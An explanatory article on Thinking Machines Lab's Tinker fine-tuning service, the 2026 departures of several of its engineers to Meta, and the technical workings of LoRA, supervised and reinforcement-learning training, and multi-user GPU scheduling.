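# Tinker and the engineers who left Thinking Machines Lab for Meta in 2026

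## Thinking Machines Lab, Meta and the four hires

Thinking Machines Lab is an artificial-intelligence company in San Francisco. Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, launched it in February 2025. Its first product, Tinker, lets people train large language models on hardware the company runs, using a short program on their own computer. In April 2026 Business Insider reported that Joshua Gross, who says he built and shipped Tinker, had gone to work for Meta. Similar reports followed within days about three of his colleagues: Mark Jen, the inference engineer Yinghai Lu and the researcher Tianyi Zhang.

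### The company and its money

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and announced the new company on 18 February 2025. *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the announcement covered 29 employees. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, became chief scientist, and Barret Zoph, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, became chief technology officer. Goldman traced at least seven of the 29 to OpenAI and others to Meta, Google DeepMind, Character.AI and Mistral. But Weights & Biases' *Thinking Machines Lab*, posted the following day, gives a hand count of 21 former OpenAI people. Later accounts tend to round the team up to 30.

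Confusing co-founders with founding members would distort a count of who left. *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* (Rumage, 2026) lists six co-founders: Murati, Schulman, Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. "Founding member" is a broader term that covers anyone listed as part of the founding team on an early version of the company's website. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) calls Zoph and Metz co-founders, but describes Sam Schoenholz, who left in the same week, as a member of the founding team. Gross, Jen and Lu were founding members but not co-founders.

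In July 2025 the company raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion in a seed round, a young company's first large sale of shares, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Kahn and Goldman call it the largest seed round ever in Silicon Valley. The investors were paying for the team and its plans, since Tinker did not come out until October. By November 2025 the company was reportedly seeking another $5 billion at a valuation of $50 billion. Press accounts from April 2026 still give the $12 billion valuation, so a round at the higher valuation had evidently not closed by then.

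Thinking Machines first released Tinker as a test version to a limited group of users. It was the company's only product on the market for the next nine months, until the company released its own language model, Inkling, in July 2026. Tinker was still the only product when news broke that Gross, who said he had built it, was leaving.

### What Tinker works on

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. A program uses the weights and the text so far to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the finished weights, and anyone may download them and run the model. Journalists often call these models "open source", although their developers often don't publish the training data. A closed model's weights stay on its owner's machines. Rumage's list of the models that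 Tinker users could modify at the start of 2026 included Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek V3.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, all open-weight.

Developers first train a model on a very large amount of general text, which is by far the longest stage. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, for instance to make the model follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on new data or rewards, usually to make it better at one kind of task. The terms overlap a good deal, but people mostly use "post-training" for what an AI company does to its own model before release and "fine-tuning" for what a customer does to that model later. Rumage's examples of such customers are a medical researcher who needs a model for patterns in rare diseases and a legal team that needs one trained on its industry's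 regulations.

Users can fine-tune a model on Tinker in two ways. In supervised learning, the user supplies examples of good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, the user's program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Both methods use LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights.

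Inference, Lu's specialty, means running a trained model to get output. Every chatbot answer requires it, and so does every attempt a model makes during reinforcement learning, which is why a training service needs people who are good at it.

All of this runs on GPUs, or graphics processing units. These chips were designed to draw images, which takes many simple calculations at once, as does training a model. The largest open-weight models do not fit in the memory of a single GPU, so training one requires splitting the work over many chips and synchronizing them. This is difficult and expensive, and Tinker handles it for the user. Tinker has an API, or application programming interface, which is a fixed set of commands that one program can send to another. A researcher's script on a laptop sends the commands, and the GPUs at Thinking Machines carry them out. The user still has to know what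 to train on and how to tell whether the training worked, and Rumage notes that Tinker requires a fair amount of machine-learning expertise.

### Meta's attempt to buy the company

Meta Superintelligence Labs is the division of Meta that builds its AI models, including the Muse family, whose first model came out in April 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, created the division in June 2025 and chose Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, to lead it.

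Zuckerberg had also tried to buy all of Thinking Machines. The Wall Street Journal reported the attempt in August 2025, according to Ha's *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Andrew Tulloch heads to Meta* (2025), published two months later. The talks seem to have taken place that spring, since TechCrunch's *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain*, published on 24 April 2026, dates them to "around this time last year". Meta reportedly offered about $1 billion, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). If that figure is right, the offer was about a twelfth of the value investors put on the company in July 2025, which would largely explain a refusal.

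The accounts differ on whether the talks led to an offer. Rumage and The Next Web describe an offer that Murati turned down, and Ha also mentions an offer, but TechCrunch's April 2026 article mentions only talks. Rumage also reports that Murati can outvote the rest of the board, so any decision was probably hers.

After its attempt to buy Thinking Machines failed, Meta approached Tulloch, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal. He left for Meta in October 2025. The Next Web interprets everything since as a single plan to hire the founding team one by one because Meta couldn't buy the company. The order of events fits that interpretation, but other companies were also hiring from Thinking Machines at the time. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and Devendra Chaplot went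 to Elon Musk's xAI in March. Thinking Machines was also hiring from Meta.

It is less clear why people left. Kahn and Goldman, writing about the January departures, point to cash pay that a startup cannot match, shares that are easier to sell at a large company, a shortage of GPUs, and uncertainty about what Thinking Machines meant to sell. Their main source, an unnamed former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff, thought the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that the worries about product direction had since eased. This is one person's view of people who were going to OpenAI. It may well also apply to Gross, Jen, Lu and Zhang, who went to Meta a few months later, but it is weak evidence about them.

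### The order of the four moves

Gross's move to Meta is the earliest with a date. He joined in March 2026, according to his LinkedIn profile. Infinity Compliance's *Meta poaches another founding member from Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* cites the profile and credits Business Insider with the story. The news came out weeks after he joined, and Ziyauddin (2026) had relayed it by 16 April in *Meta Hires Fifth Talent From Mira Murati’s Startup*.

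The reports on Jen, Lu and Zhang came days later. On 24 April, TechCrunch wrote that Business Insider's updated tally had appeared "last week", which, taken literally, means no later than 19 April, so all four names probably became public within about a week.

The moves were therefore reported in April 2026, but at least one happened earlier. Some sources have already confused the two dates. TrueUp, a site that collects data on technology jobs, lists Gross's departure from Thinking Machines under April 2026, although his own profile lists him at Meta a month earlier. He could have formally remained an employee of Thinking Machines for a while, but the simpler explanation is that TrueUp took the date from the news.

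### Five founding members, or seven

Business Insider kept a running total of the founding members Meta had hired. Gross was the fifth, and Jen and Lu brought the total to seven, a figure TechCrunch repeated on 24 April. The total excludes Zhang, because the reports describe Zhang as an AI researcher and not as a founding member. So three of the four hires are among the seven founding members.

Seven is the better figure for late April. The Next Web still reported five on 21 April, but by TechCrunch's dating the higher total was already out. The Next Web's article treats Gross as the most recent departure and omits Jen and Lu, so it appears to draw on the first report but not the second.

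The published reports name only six of the seven: Tulloch, Christian Gibson, Noah Shpak, Gross, Jen and Lu. If Gross was the fifth to join Meta, four people went before him, and only three of the named six (Tulloch, Gibson and Shpak) can be among them. The seventh person therefore joined before Gross, unless Business Insider revised its list along the way. That person cannot be Metz, who was at OpenAI in April and joined Meta Superintelligence Labs only in August, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. Metz would bring the number of founding team members Meta has ever hired to eight. That count includes Tulloch, who was leaving by September, according to Albergotti (2026) in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*.

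Some retellings miscount the departures in other ways. Infinity Compliance calls Gross the fifth founding member to *leave the startup*, which cannot be right because Meta had already hired four others, and Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had gone to OpenAI. The Next Web overstates the share of the team that left. It counts five departures to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI, and concludes that Murati's company has lost most of the team it was built around. Nine people out of 29 is a little under a third, and correcting the five to seven raises the tally to eleven, or 38 percent. The claim also fails for the six co-founders, of whom three (Tulloch, Zoph and Metz) had left by April. Losing over a third of a founding team in fourteen months is still serious for a young company.

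### Where the information comes from

Nearly everything public about the four hires comes from Business Insider. Several outlets repeat its reporting on Gross, sometimes introducing errors, so agreement among their articles is weak confirmation. Where they disagree, the most likely cause is that someone misread or missed a Business Insider story.

The second kind of evidence is what the hires wrote about themselves, mostly on LinkedIn. These profiles are good evidence of an employer, a job title and a starting month, because colleagues would notice a false entry, but they are weaker evidence of who did what. Gross says that he built and shipped Tinker. He is in a position to know, but he is also describing his own work to future employers and colleagues, and a service of that size has more than one builder.

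The third is the early team list on the Thinking Machines website. It can show only whether someone belonged to the founding team, not what work they did. The list is no longer on the home page. By July 2025, Thinking Machines Lab described its staff there only as "scientists, engineers, and builders" and named the products they had worked on elsewhere. The wording was the same a year later.

A Thinking Machines Lab spokesperson confirmed to the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that Tulloch had left, citing personal reasons. In April 2026, a spokesperson declined to comment to TechCrunch on employees moving between the company and Meta.

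Meta also hired Daniel Gross, a co-founder of the startup Safe Superintelligence, for the same AI effort in 2025. He has no connection with Tinker, but a report about "Gross at Meta" that gives no first name could refer to either man.

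## How a training run on Tinker works

Training a language model means repeating a short loop many times. A program runs text through the model, measures how far off the predictions were, calculates a small change to each trainable weight that would reduce the error, and makes those changes. On Tinker, the user's script runs this loop, but every step that uses or changes the model's weights happens on the company's machines.

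### Who does what

*Tinker*, the front page of Thinking Machines Lab's manual for the service, describes how the user and the company split the work. The user supplies the data or, for reinforcement learning, an environment, which is a program that sets problems and scores answers. The user also writes the training loop, the tests of the finished model and the loss function, the formula that turns predictions into a single measure of error. The company handles everything else, including hardware failures. To switch from a model with 1 billion weights to one with a trillion, the user changes only the model's name in the script.

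Many fine-tuning services require much less of the customer, who uploads a file of example conversations, perhaps picks the number of passes through it, and gets back a finished model. That is convenient, but the provider has already chosen the loss function and the order of the steps. Someone who wants to score answers with their own program, or change the data halfway through because the model is struggling, needs control of the training loop. Tinker gives users that control, so they can also make mistakes in the loop. Thinking Machines warns that the service is no "magic black box" that makes fine-tuning easy.

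### The four main functions

A run starts when the script specifies a base model and creates a "training client". This object represents one adapter, the small set of added weights that the run will train. The script then mainly calls four functions.

The script calls `forward_backward` with a batch of examples and the name of a loss function. It sends the text as tokens, the numbered word fragments that language models process, and each example includes whatever the loss function needs, such as the correct next token at every position. In the forward pass, the GPUs run the text through the model and compute a probability for each correct token, and the loss function combines these probabilities into one number, the loss. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives, for each trainable weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The script gets back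 the loss and the log-probability of each token (the natural logarithm of its probability, which is 0 for a certainty and more negative for less likely tokens). The gradients accumulate on the server without changing the weights, so a script can add up gradients from several batches before it updates the weights.

`optim_step` updates the weights. The script sends only settings, mainly the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move. The server applies the accumulated gradients using Adam, a standard rule that adapts the step for each weight to the size of its recent gradients. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient*, the current reference for these functions, this is the AdamW from the PyTorch library, but with weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) off by default. Users can choose another optimizer, Dimuon, when they create the model. The script receives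 little more than confirmation that the step is done.

`sample` generates text. The script sends a prompt, the number of answers to generate, and limits such as a maximum length, and gets back the tokens of each answer. The sampler can also return the probability the model gave each token when generating it, which reinforcement learning needs. Before sampling, the script has to make one call to pass the newly trained weights to the sampler. By default, this call takes a snapshot, so further training doesn't change the model being sampled.

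`save_state` stores the adapter and the Adam optimizer's running averages, and returns a path that a later script can use to resume training exactly where this one stopped. Another function saves only the adapter, which is faster and is enough for generating text. Users can also download the trained weights and run the model with another company.

Each of these calls immediately returns a "future", an object the script uses later to get the result, so the script can keep running in the meantime. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Documentation*, a single-file manual from 2025, advises sending `forward_backward` and `optim_step` together without waiting in between, because the company's GPUs train in cycles of about ten seconds and a late request misses its cycle.

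Tinker's four functions are easy to learn, but using them to train a good model takes many small decisions. Thinking Machines Lab gave this as its reason for releasing the Tinker Cookbook, an open-source library of training code that runs on top of the service. The Cookbook has complete loops for supervised and reinforcement learning, code for testing models, and helpers for choosing settings. It also has "renderers", which turn a conversation into the exact sequence of tokens that a particular model requires and mark which tokens to train on. Tested code is useful here because mistakes often make the model worse without producing an error message.

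### LoRA

LoRA is short for low-rank adaptation. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in 2021. A language model's weights sit mostly in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA replaces each chosen matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ stays fixed during training. If it has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W₀. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and it is usually far smaller than either dimension of W₀. The constant α scales the change. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the first forward pass gives the same output as the base model.

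A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16,777,216 numbers, and full fine-tuning would adjust all of them. At rank 32, Tinker's default in the 2025 manual, LoRA's matrices A and B each hold 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. LoRA trains only these 262,144 numbers, about 1.6 percent as many as full fine-tuning. The count rises in proportion to the rank, so rank 128 would train 6.25 percent as many.

The saving in computation is smaller. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study that John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, gives the arithmetic for a square matrix with N rows. For each token, the forward pass takes N² multiplications (each with an addition). The backward pass takes N² to carry the gradient back to earlier layers and, in full fine-tuning, another N² to find the gradient of the matrix. LoRA skips that last step but adds 6Nr multiplications for its two small matrices.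 For the matrix above, this comes to 34.3 million multiplications against 50.3 million, or 68 percent. Memory use falls by more, since full fine-tuning stores a gradient and Adam's averages for every weight in the model. Small adapters also let many training runs share the same GPUs, which is why the company chose LoRA for Tinker.

### One step of supervised learning

Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 202* works through a tiny example with a small Qwen model. The prompt, "The capital of France is", has five tokens, and the desired answer, "Paris.", has two, including the full stop.

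The model predicts the next token at each position, so the script makes two copies of the seven-token sequence. The input leaves out the last token and the list of targets leaves out the first, so each has six positions. The script also sends a weight of 0 for the four positions whose targets belong to the prompt and 1 for the two whose targets belong to the answer, so the model isn't trained to write the question.

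The loss function is cross-entropy, which adds up the negative log-probabilities of the targets, each multiplied by its weight:

loss = −Σ weight × log p(target)

A model that assigned both answer tokens a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. The tutorial's printed loss is 1.1715, and since e to the power −1.1715 is 0.31, the model gave the continuation "Paris." a probability of about 31 percent. The tutorial stops there because it only compares loss functions. In a real run, the script would next call `optim_step`, which would adjust A and B slightly to make "Paris." a little more likely.

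One example in the 2025 manual does train a model. It makes six updates on the same seven phrases and their translations into Pig Latin, the children's word game. The model then translates "coffee break" eight times. The answers include "offey-coy eak-bray" and "offecay akebay", and only one of the eight has the right letters in the right order, with stray dashes in between. The model has picked up the general sound of Pig Latin but doesn't reliably follow the rule, which is about what one would expect from seven examples.

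### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose the task is a mathematics problem with a known solution. The script calls `sample` to generate four answers and saves the log-probability of every token in them. The user's code then checks each final result and assigns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1.

The average reward is 0.5. Subtracting it from each reward gives the advantages, which are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Training will make the tokens of the two correct answers more likely and those of the two wrong answers less likely. If all four answers had been correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. The difficulty of the problems therefore matters a good deal.

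Comparing answers within a group comes from GRPO, a method that researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would turn the advantages here into +1 and −1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions* leaves this choice to the user, because the user's code calculates the advantages before Tinker receives them. The Cookbook's main scripts similarly center the rewards within each group.

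Each answer now becomes one training example, containing the tokens, the log-probabilities from sampling, and the advantages. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage, and the prompt tokens get zero. The script sends all four examples to `forward_backward`.

By then the model may have changed a little since it wrote the answers, for example because the script has already made one update with them. If a token had a probability of 0.20 at sampling and now has 0.25, its importance ratio is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. The `importance_sampling` loss function multiplies the advantage by this ratio to correct for the answers having come from a slightly different model. (The ratio can also differ from 1 because the sampler and the trainer don't compute exactly the same probabilities from the same weights.) If the token belongs to a correct answer, it contributes 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 to the total that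 training tries to increase.

Nothing limits the ratio, however, and a few very large ones can wreck a run. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, deals with this by clipping. In Thinking Machines Lab's *PPO* the ratio has a floor of 0.8 and a ceiling of 1.2 unless the user sets other values. The loss function computes the contribution once with the true ratio and once with the clipped ratio, and keeps the smaller result:

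| Answer | Advantage | With the true ratio, 1.25 | With the clipped ratio, 1.20 | PPO keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.5 | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −0.625 | −0.600 | −0.625 |

In the correct answer, the token's contribution is capped at 0.600. Raising its probability further would not increase that contribution, so its gradient is zero and it no longer changes the weights. In the wrong answer, the token has become more likely when it should have become less likely, so clipping has no effect and PPO applies the full correction.

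An example in the tutorial shows how much the choice of loss function can matter. It reuses "Paris." with an advantage of +1 and a made-up log-probability at sampling of −1.5, or 22 percent, for each of the two tokens. The results imply that the model's real probabilities were about 0.69 and 0.45, so the ratios are about 3.1 and 2.0. Importance sampling gives a loss of −5.10, the sum of the two ratios with the sign reversed. PPO caps both ratios at 1.2 and gives −2.40. Because both tokens are over the cap, the model would learn nothing from this example with PPO. CISPO, another built-in loss function, also caps the ratio but uses it as a fixed weight on the log-probability, so both tokens would still count. Thinking Machines recommends starting with importance sampling and switching to PPO or CISPO if large updates make training unstable.

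After `forward_backward`, the script calls `optim_step`, passes the new weights to the sampler, and starts again with new problems. Tinker sums the loss over all tokens, so a long answer counts for more than a short one unless the user scales the advantages to compensate.

### What *LoRA Without Regret* found

Tinker offers only LoRA, so its usefulness depends on how much performance is lost by training 1 or 2 percent of a model's weights instead of all of them. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines Lab concluded that for most post-training, no performance is lost. The company was days from releasing Tinker and had an obvious interest in that result, but it described its experiments in enough detail for others to repeat them.

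The researchers used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and varied the rank from 1 to 512. For supervised learning, they trained on Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and answers, and on part of OpenThoughts 3, which contains worked reasoning. They tried a range of learning rates for every combination and compared the best run from each. They measured loss rather than test scores because loss gives smoother curves that don't depend on a particular task.

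High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve. Lower ranks kept up for a while and then fell behind, with the lowest falling behind first. The researchers attribute this to the adapter running out of capacity, which slows its learning but doesn't stop it. The 2025 manual gives a rough rule based on this: LoRA should do well if it trains at least as many numbers as there are answer tokens in the data. By the study's count, a rank-256 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 has 0.70 billion numbers, so one at rank 32 has about 88 million. That is enough for most collections of instructions, but not for continued training on billions of tokens, where LoRA should do significantly worse, according to the manual.

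LoRA also performed worse than full fine-tuning with large batches in some experiments. On 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap widened as the batch size grew, and a higher rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so users can mostly avoid the problem.

Putting LoRA adapters only on the attention layers, which let a model draw on earlier tokens, worked clearly worse than putting them on the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. Many people had adapted only the attention layers, following the original LoRA paper. The number of trained weights doesn't explain the difference. Attention-only LoRA at rank 256 did worse than MLP-only LoRA at rank 128, although each trained about a quarter of a billion weights.

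The most practical finding is that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. A fit across 14 models gave a factor of 9.8, though it seemed closer to 15 for runs of under about a hundred steps. The best rate barely depended on the rank, because the formula divides by r, which makes the first updates about equally large at any rank. Someone who switches a working script from full fine-tuning to LoRA and keeps the old learning rate will therefore train far too slowly, and may wrongly blame LoRA.

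The researchers could not explain the factor of ten. Their theory predicted a factor equal to the width of the model's internal vectors divided by 2α, which did not fit the measurements. The 2025 manual nevertheless seems to use that formula. Its multipliers are 32 for the smallest Llama 3.2 model and 128 for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, which equal the models' widths, 2,048 and 8,192, divided by 64, the value of 2α in the study. If Tinker scales its adapters as the study did, a user who followed the manual with the larger model would have started at about thirteen times the rate that the study supports.

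The result was stronger for reinforcement learning. On two sets of mathematics problems, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The researchers had expected this because a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, whereas in supervised learning every token of an answer carries information. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for that model has about 3 million numbers to store them in. A larger experiment, with an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model and harder problems, again gave almost identical curves for full fine-tuning and LoRA at different ranks.

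### Later tests

Other groups have confirmed the advice on learning rates. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) fills in part of the missing theory by deriving the same independence from rank mathematically, and in its tests the best rates for different ranks were typically within a factor of two. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how a poorly chosen learning rate can hurt LoRA's results. With the original settings, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by about 2 percentage points at recognizing unsafe prompts. With tuned learning rates and 15 runs of each method, LoRA scored 84.45 percent and full fine-tuning 84.07 percent.

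*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reproduces the factor of ten but attributes it to the small values of α that are normally used. With α at 256 or more, LoRA worked well at learning rates usual for full fine-tuning and reached a lower loss than raising the learning rate alone could. The Thinking Machines researchers had kept α at 32 and reported that they couldn't improve on their settings, so they may have slightly understated how well LoRA performs.

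Baseten (2025), a company that sells computing for AI models, found some support for the idea of limited capacity. It trained models to write up medical consultations. With 30,000 examples, ranks of 8 and above matched full fine-tuning, while ranks 1 and 4 did worse.

The most serious challenge to *LoRA Without Regret* concerns its use of loss to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained models on example conversations to follow branching procedures, such as booking a trip or handling an insurance claim. Another AI model played the customer, and a judge model rated the results from 1 to 5. On travel bookings, full fine-tuning scored 4.11 for carrying out the task and LoRA at most 2.54. On the longer insurance procedure, the scores were 4.47 and 2.10. Yet LoRA at rank 32 had a lower loss than full fine-tuning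 on conversations held back from training, 0.81 against 0.89. It had learned to sound like the examples but not when to take each step. If that holds generally, models with equal loss may behave quite differently, and the supervised results in *LoRA Without Regret* are weaker evidence than they seem.

This result calls for caution because Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA, and they raised α in step with the rank, which cancels the division by r. The best learning rate should then fall as the rank rises, so theirs may have been too high for the larger adapters. That could explain why rank 128 did worst of all on travel bookings, but it doesn't explain the failure at rank 16 well. There, α was the usual 32 and the learning rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines advises. A second judge model rated LoRA more favorably but still judged full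 fine-tuning better in all three procedures tested. Anyone using Tinker to build an agent that must follow a procedure should test its behavior rather than rely on the loss.

The evidence on whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning is mixed, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in settings. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a 1.5-billion-weight model on mathematics. Full fine-tuning averaged 44.9 percent, LoRA at rank 32 reached 42.5, and rank 1 reached 40.5, no better than the model before training. But they used the same learning rate for every method, and when they varied it for LoRA, they tried only lower rates. They never tested the tenfold higher rate that the Thinking Machines study recommends, so their results are weak evidence of how LoRA performs at its best.

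*Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) followed the original experiment much more closely, using the same Qwen3 model and difficult problems from the same collection. Ranks 1 to 32 scored between 76 and 79 percent, and full fine-tuning scored 77. Repeated runs of full fine-tuning varied by more than that, so the results are effectively tied and confirm that very low ranks are enough. Scores fell at higher ranks, to 73 percent at rank 64, 4.7 percent at rank 128 and 2.3 percent at rank 256. Thinking Machines had seen no such collapse. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the combination of batch size, number of updates and learning-rate schedule, and they accept that tuning each rank separately might move the threshold. Tinker users have reason to stay at rank 32 or below for reinforcement learning, since a higher rank brings no clear gain and may ruin the run.

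Two further comparisons found small gaps. In *SRPO* (2026), LoRA at rank 128 reached 97.8 percent of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a 30-question mathematics competition, a difference of less than one question. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used rewards from judge models that checked answers against lists of criteria. LoRA at rank 32 scored 0.295 with each of three such rewards, while full fine-tuning scored 0.295 with the weakest and 0.330 with the best. LoRA's unchanged score suggests that something about the adapter or its settings limited it. Detailed criteria may also carry more information than a verdict of right or wrong, which would make the argument from counting bits less applicable.

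### What the interface cannot express

Tinker's reference lists none of the many proposed variants of LoRA. The best known is DoRA, which treats the length and direction of each column of weights separately. In tests by Yin and colleagues, it scored 46.6 percent, beating both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but over three runs by Kazakov and Javat it only matched full fine-tuning. In supervised learning, Lee and Lee's *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) found that plain LoRA often matches its variants once the batch size is right. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reached a similar conclusion but put more emphasis on the learning rate. Tinker users therefore probably lose little by not having these variants.

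The limits on loss functions are more fundamental. Users can write their own with `forward_backward_custom`, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* explains how this works without sending the user's code to the server. The server runs a forward pass and returns the log-probabilities of the target tokens. The user's script computes the loss and its derivative with respect to each log-probability, then sends the derivatives back. The server uses them as weights in an ordinary `forward_backward` call, which gives the exact gradient. The extra forward pass raises the computation by half, because with LoRA the forward and backward passes each take about N² operations, as counted above, and this adds another N². The wait can be up to three times as long. In the newest version, some custom loss functions can run on the server in a single pass.

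This covers many methods, including those that compare a preferred answer with a rejected one. But the function receives only log-probabilities from the model, so a user can't write a loss that depends on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer. That rules out training a model to keep some internal representation unchanged, or penalizing it when a detector finds signs of deception in its activations. A user also can't attach a new output to the network. The classic form of PPO trains a second output, called a critic, to predict the reward, and on Tinker the user would have to run the critic elsewhere or do without one, as GRPO does. Matching a larger model's full range of predictions is also awkward, because the script has to list the candidate tokens at each position and the manual describes this only for small sets.

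Tinker offers only two optimizers, Adam and Dimuon. The highest LoRA rank in the 2025 manual was 128, with ranks of 512 and above planned. In the same manual, the company said it expected to add image input and full fine-tuning. Tinker now accepts images, but Thinking Machines Lab still lists LoRA as the only kind of fine-tuning available.

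## How Tinker shares GPUs among many users

Tinker would cost far more if its customers didn't share GPUs, since few of them could keep a large model busy on their own.

### Why one user leaves GPUs idle

The largest models on Tinker need many GPUs just to hold their weights. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, which take up 2,000 GB at two bytes each. An Nvidia H200, a common GPU for this kind of work, has 141 GB of memory, so the model would need 15 H200s. Anyone who rents them pays by the hour, even when the GPUs are idle.

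GPUs often sit idle during reinforcement learning. The trainer waits while the model writes its answers, the sampler waits while the trainer updates the weights, and both wait while the user's program scores the results. *MARLaaS* (Yu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the idle time on Huawei's AI chips while training three sizes of Qwen3 model, one run at a time, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. When some chips did only training and the others only wrote answers, the chips were idle 73 to 93 percent of the time. When training and writing took turns on the same chips, they were still idle 58 to 81 percent of the time. This task is demanding, because an answer can involve up to five searches and a second model grades it, but many people want to train such agents.

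Supervised learning involves less waiting, but small batches also waste GPU time. A GPU has to read each weight from memory before using it, which takes the same time whether the weight is used for six tokens or sixty. Training on just "The capital of France is Paris." would mean reading the whole model from memory to make six predictions. Larger batches use the hardware more efficiently, but the model often learns less from each example, and in Thinking Machines' own experiments LoRA did worse relative to full fine-tuning when batches were large. A shared service can avoid this tradeoff by processing many users' small batches together.

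### One base model, many adapters

With LoRA, a weight matrix turns an input x into W₀x + (α/r)BAx. The first term takes most of the arithmetic, and W₀ is the same for every user, so a server can multiply many users' tokens by W₀ in one batch and then add to each token the small correction from its owner's A and B. Each user's A and B get their gradients only from that user's tokens, so sharing doesn't mix one person's training with another's. In full fine-tuning, every user would have a different W₀ after the first update, and the server could no longer batch that multiplication across users.

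Full fine-tuning would also take up far more memory. Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026) describes a service that accepts the same commands as Tinker, and gives file sizes for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights: 8.06 GB for the full model and 0.26 GB for an adapter of rank 32. With the gradient and Adam's two averages, the trained weights take up four times that space if everything has the same precision. Ten users doing full fine-tuning would then need about 322 GB. Ten users with adapters would need one copy of the base model and ten sets of about 1.06 GB, or 19 GB in total. (Both figures leave out the working memory for each batch, which depends on its length.)

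Small adapters also make it faster to pass updated weights from the trainer to the sampler, which reinforcement learning requires after every update. In Mind Lab's tests with the same model, building and loading a complete new copy took 72 seconds, while loading only the adapter took 0.04 seconds. With a 30-billion-weight model, the speedup was smaller, from 402 seconds to 46.

The server still has to keep each user's work separate. In *OpenTinker* (2026), another system of this type, users share the base model, but each has their own adapter, optimizer averages, checkpoints and snapshots. The sampler reads only finished snapshots, so it never loads a partly updated adapter.

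### Worker pools and clock cycles

*Under the Hood*, a page of Thinking Machines' Tinker documentation, explains how the service shares GPUs among users. When a script creates a training client, the service assigns the run to a worker pool, a group of machines that work in lock-step on one base model. The pool repeatedly runs a forward and backward pass, then an optimizer step. Each repetition is called a clock cycle and can include several users' adapters. The company compares the pool to one large training run that many LoRA models share.

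A late request has to wait for the next cycle, so a script's speed depends heavily on how it sends its requests. Suppose a cycle takes 10 seconds, roughly the figure in the 2025 manual. A simple script calls `forward_backward`, which runs in cycle 1, and waits for the result. The result arrives just after cycle 2 has started, so the script's next call, `optim_step`, runs in cycle 3. The training step takes three cycles, or 30 seconds, and at that rate 1,000 steps take 8.3 hours.

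If the script sends both requests together, they run in the same cycle. Each step then takes one 10-second cycle, so 1,000 steps could take 2.8 hours. But if the script waits for each result before sending the next batch, it will again be slightly late and miss every second cycle, doubling the total to 5.6 hours. To use every cycle, it has to send the next batch while the pool is still working on the current one.

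| How the script sends requests | Cycles per step | Time for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for `forward_backward` before calling `optim_step` | 3 | 8.3 hours |
| Sends both together, then waits before the next batch | 2 | 5.6 hours |
| Sends both together and the next batch early | 1 | 2.8 hours |

Thinking Machines counts three cycles for a single step of the script in the first row. If that script also misses a cycle between steps, as the script in the second row does, a long run would need four cycles per step and take 11.1 hours.

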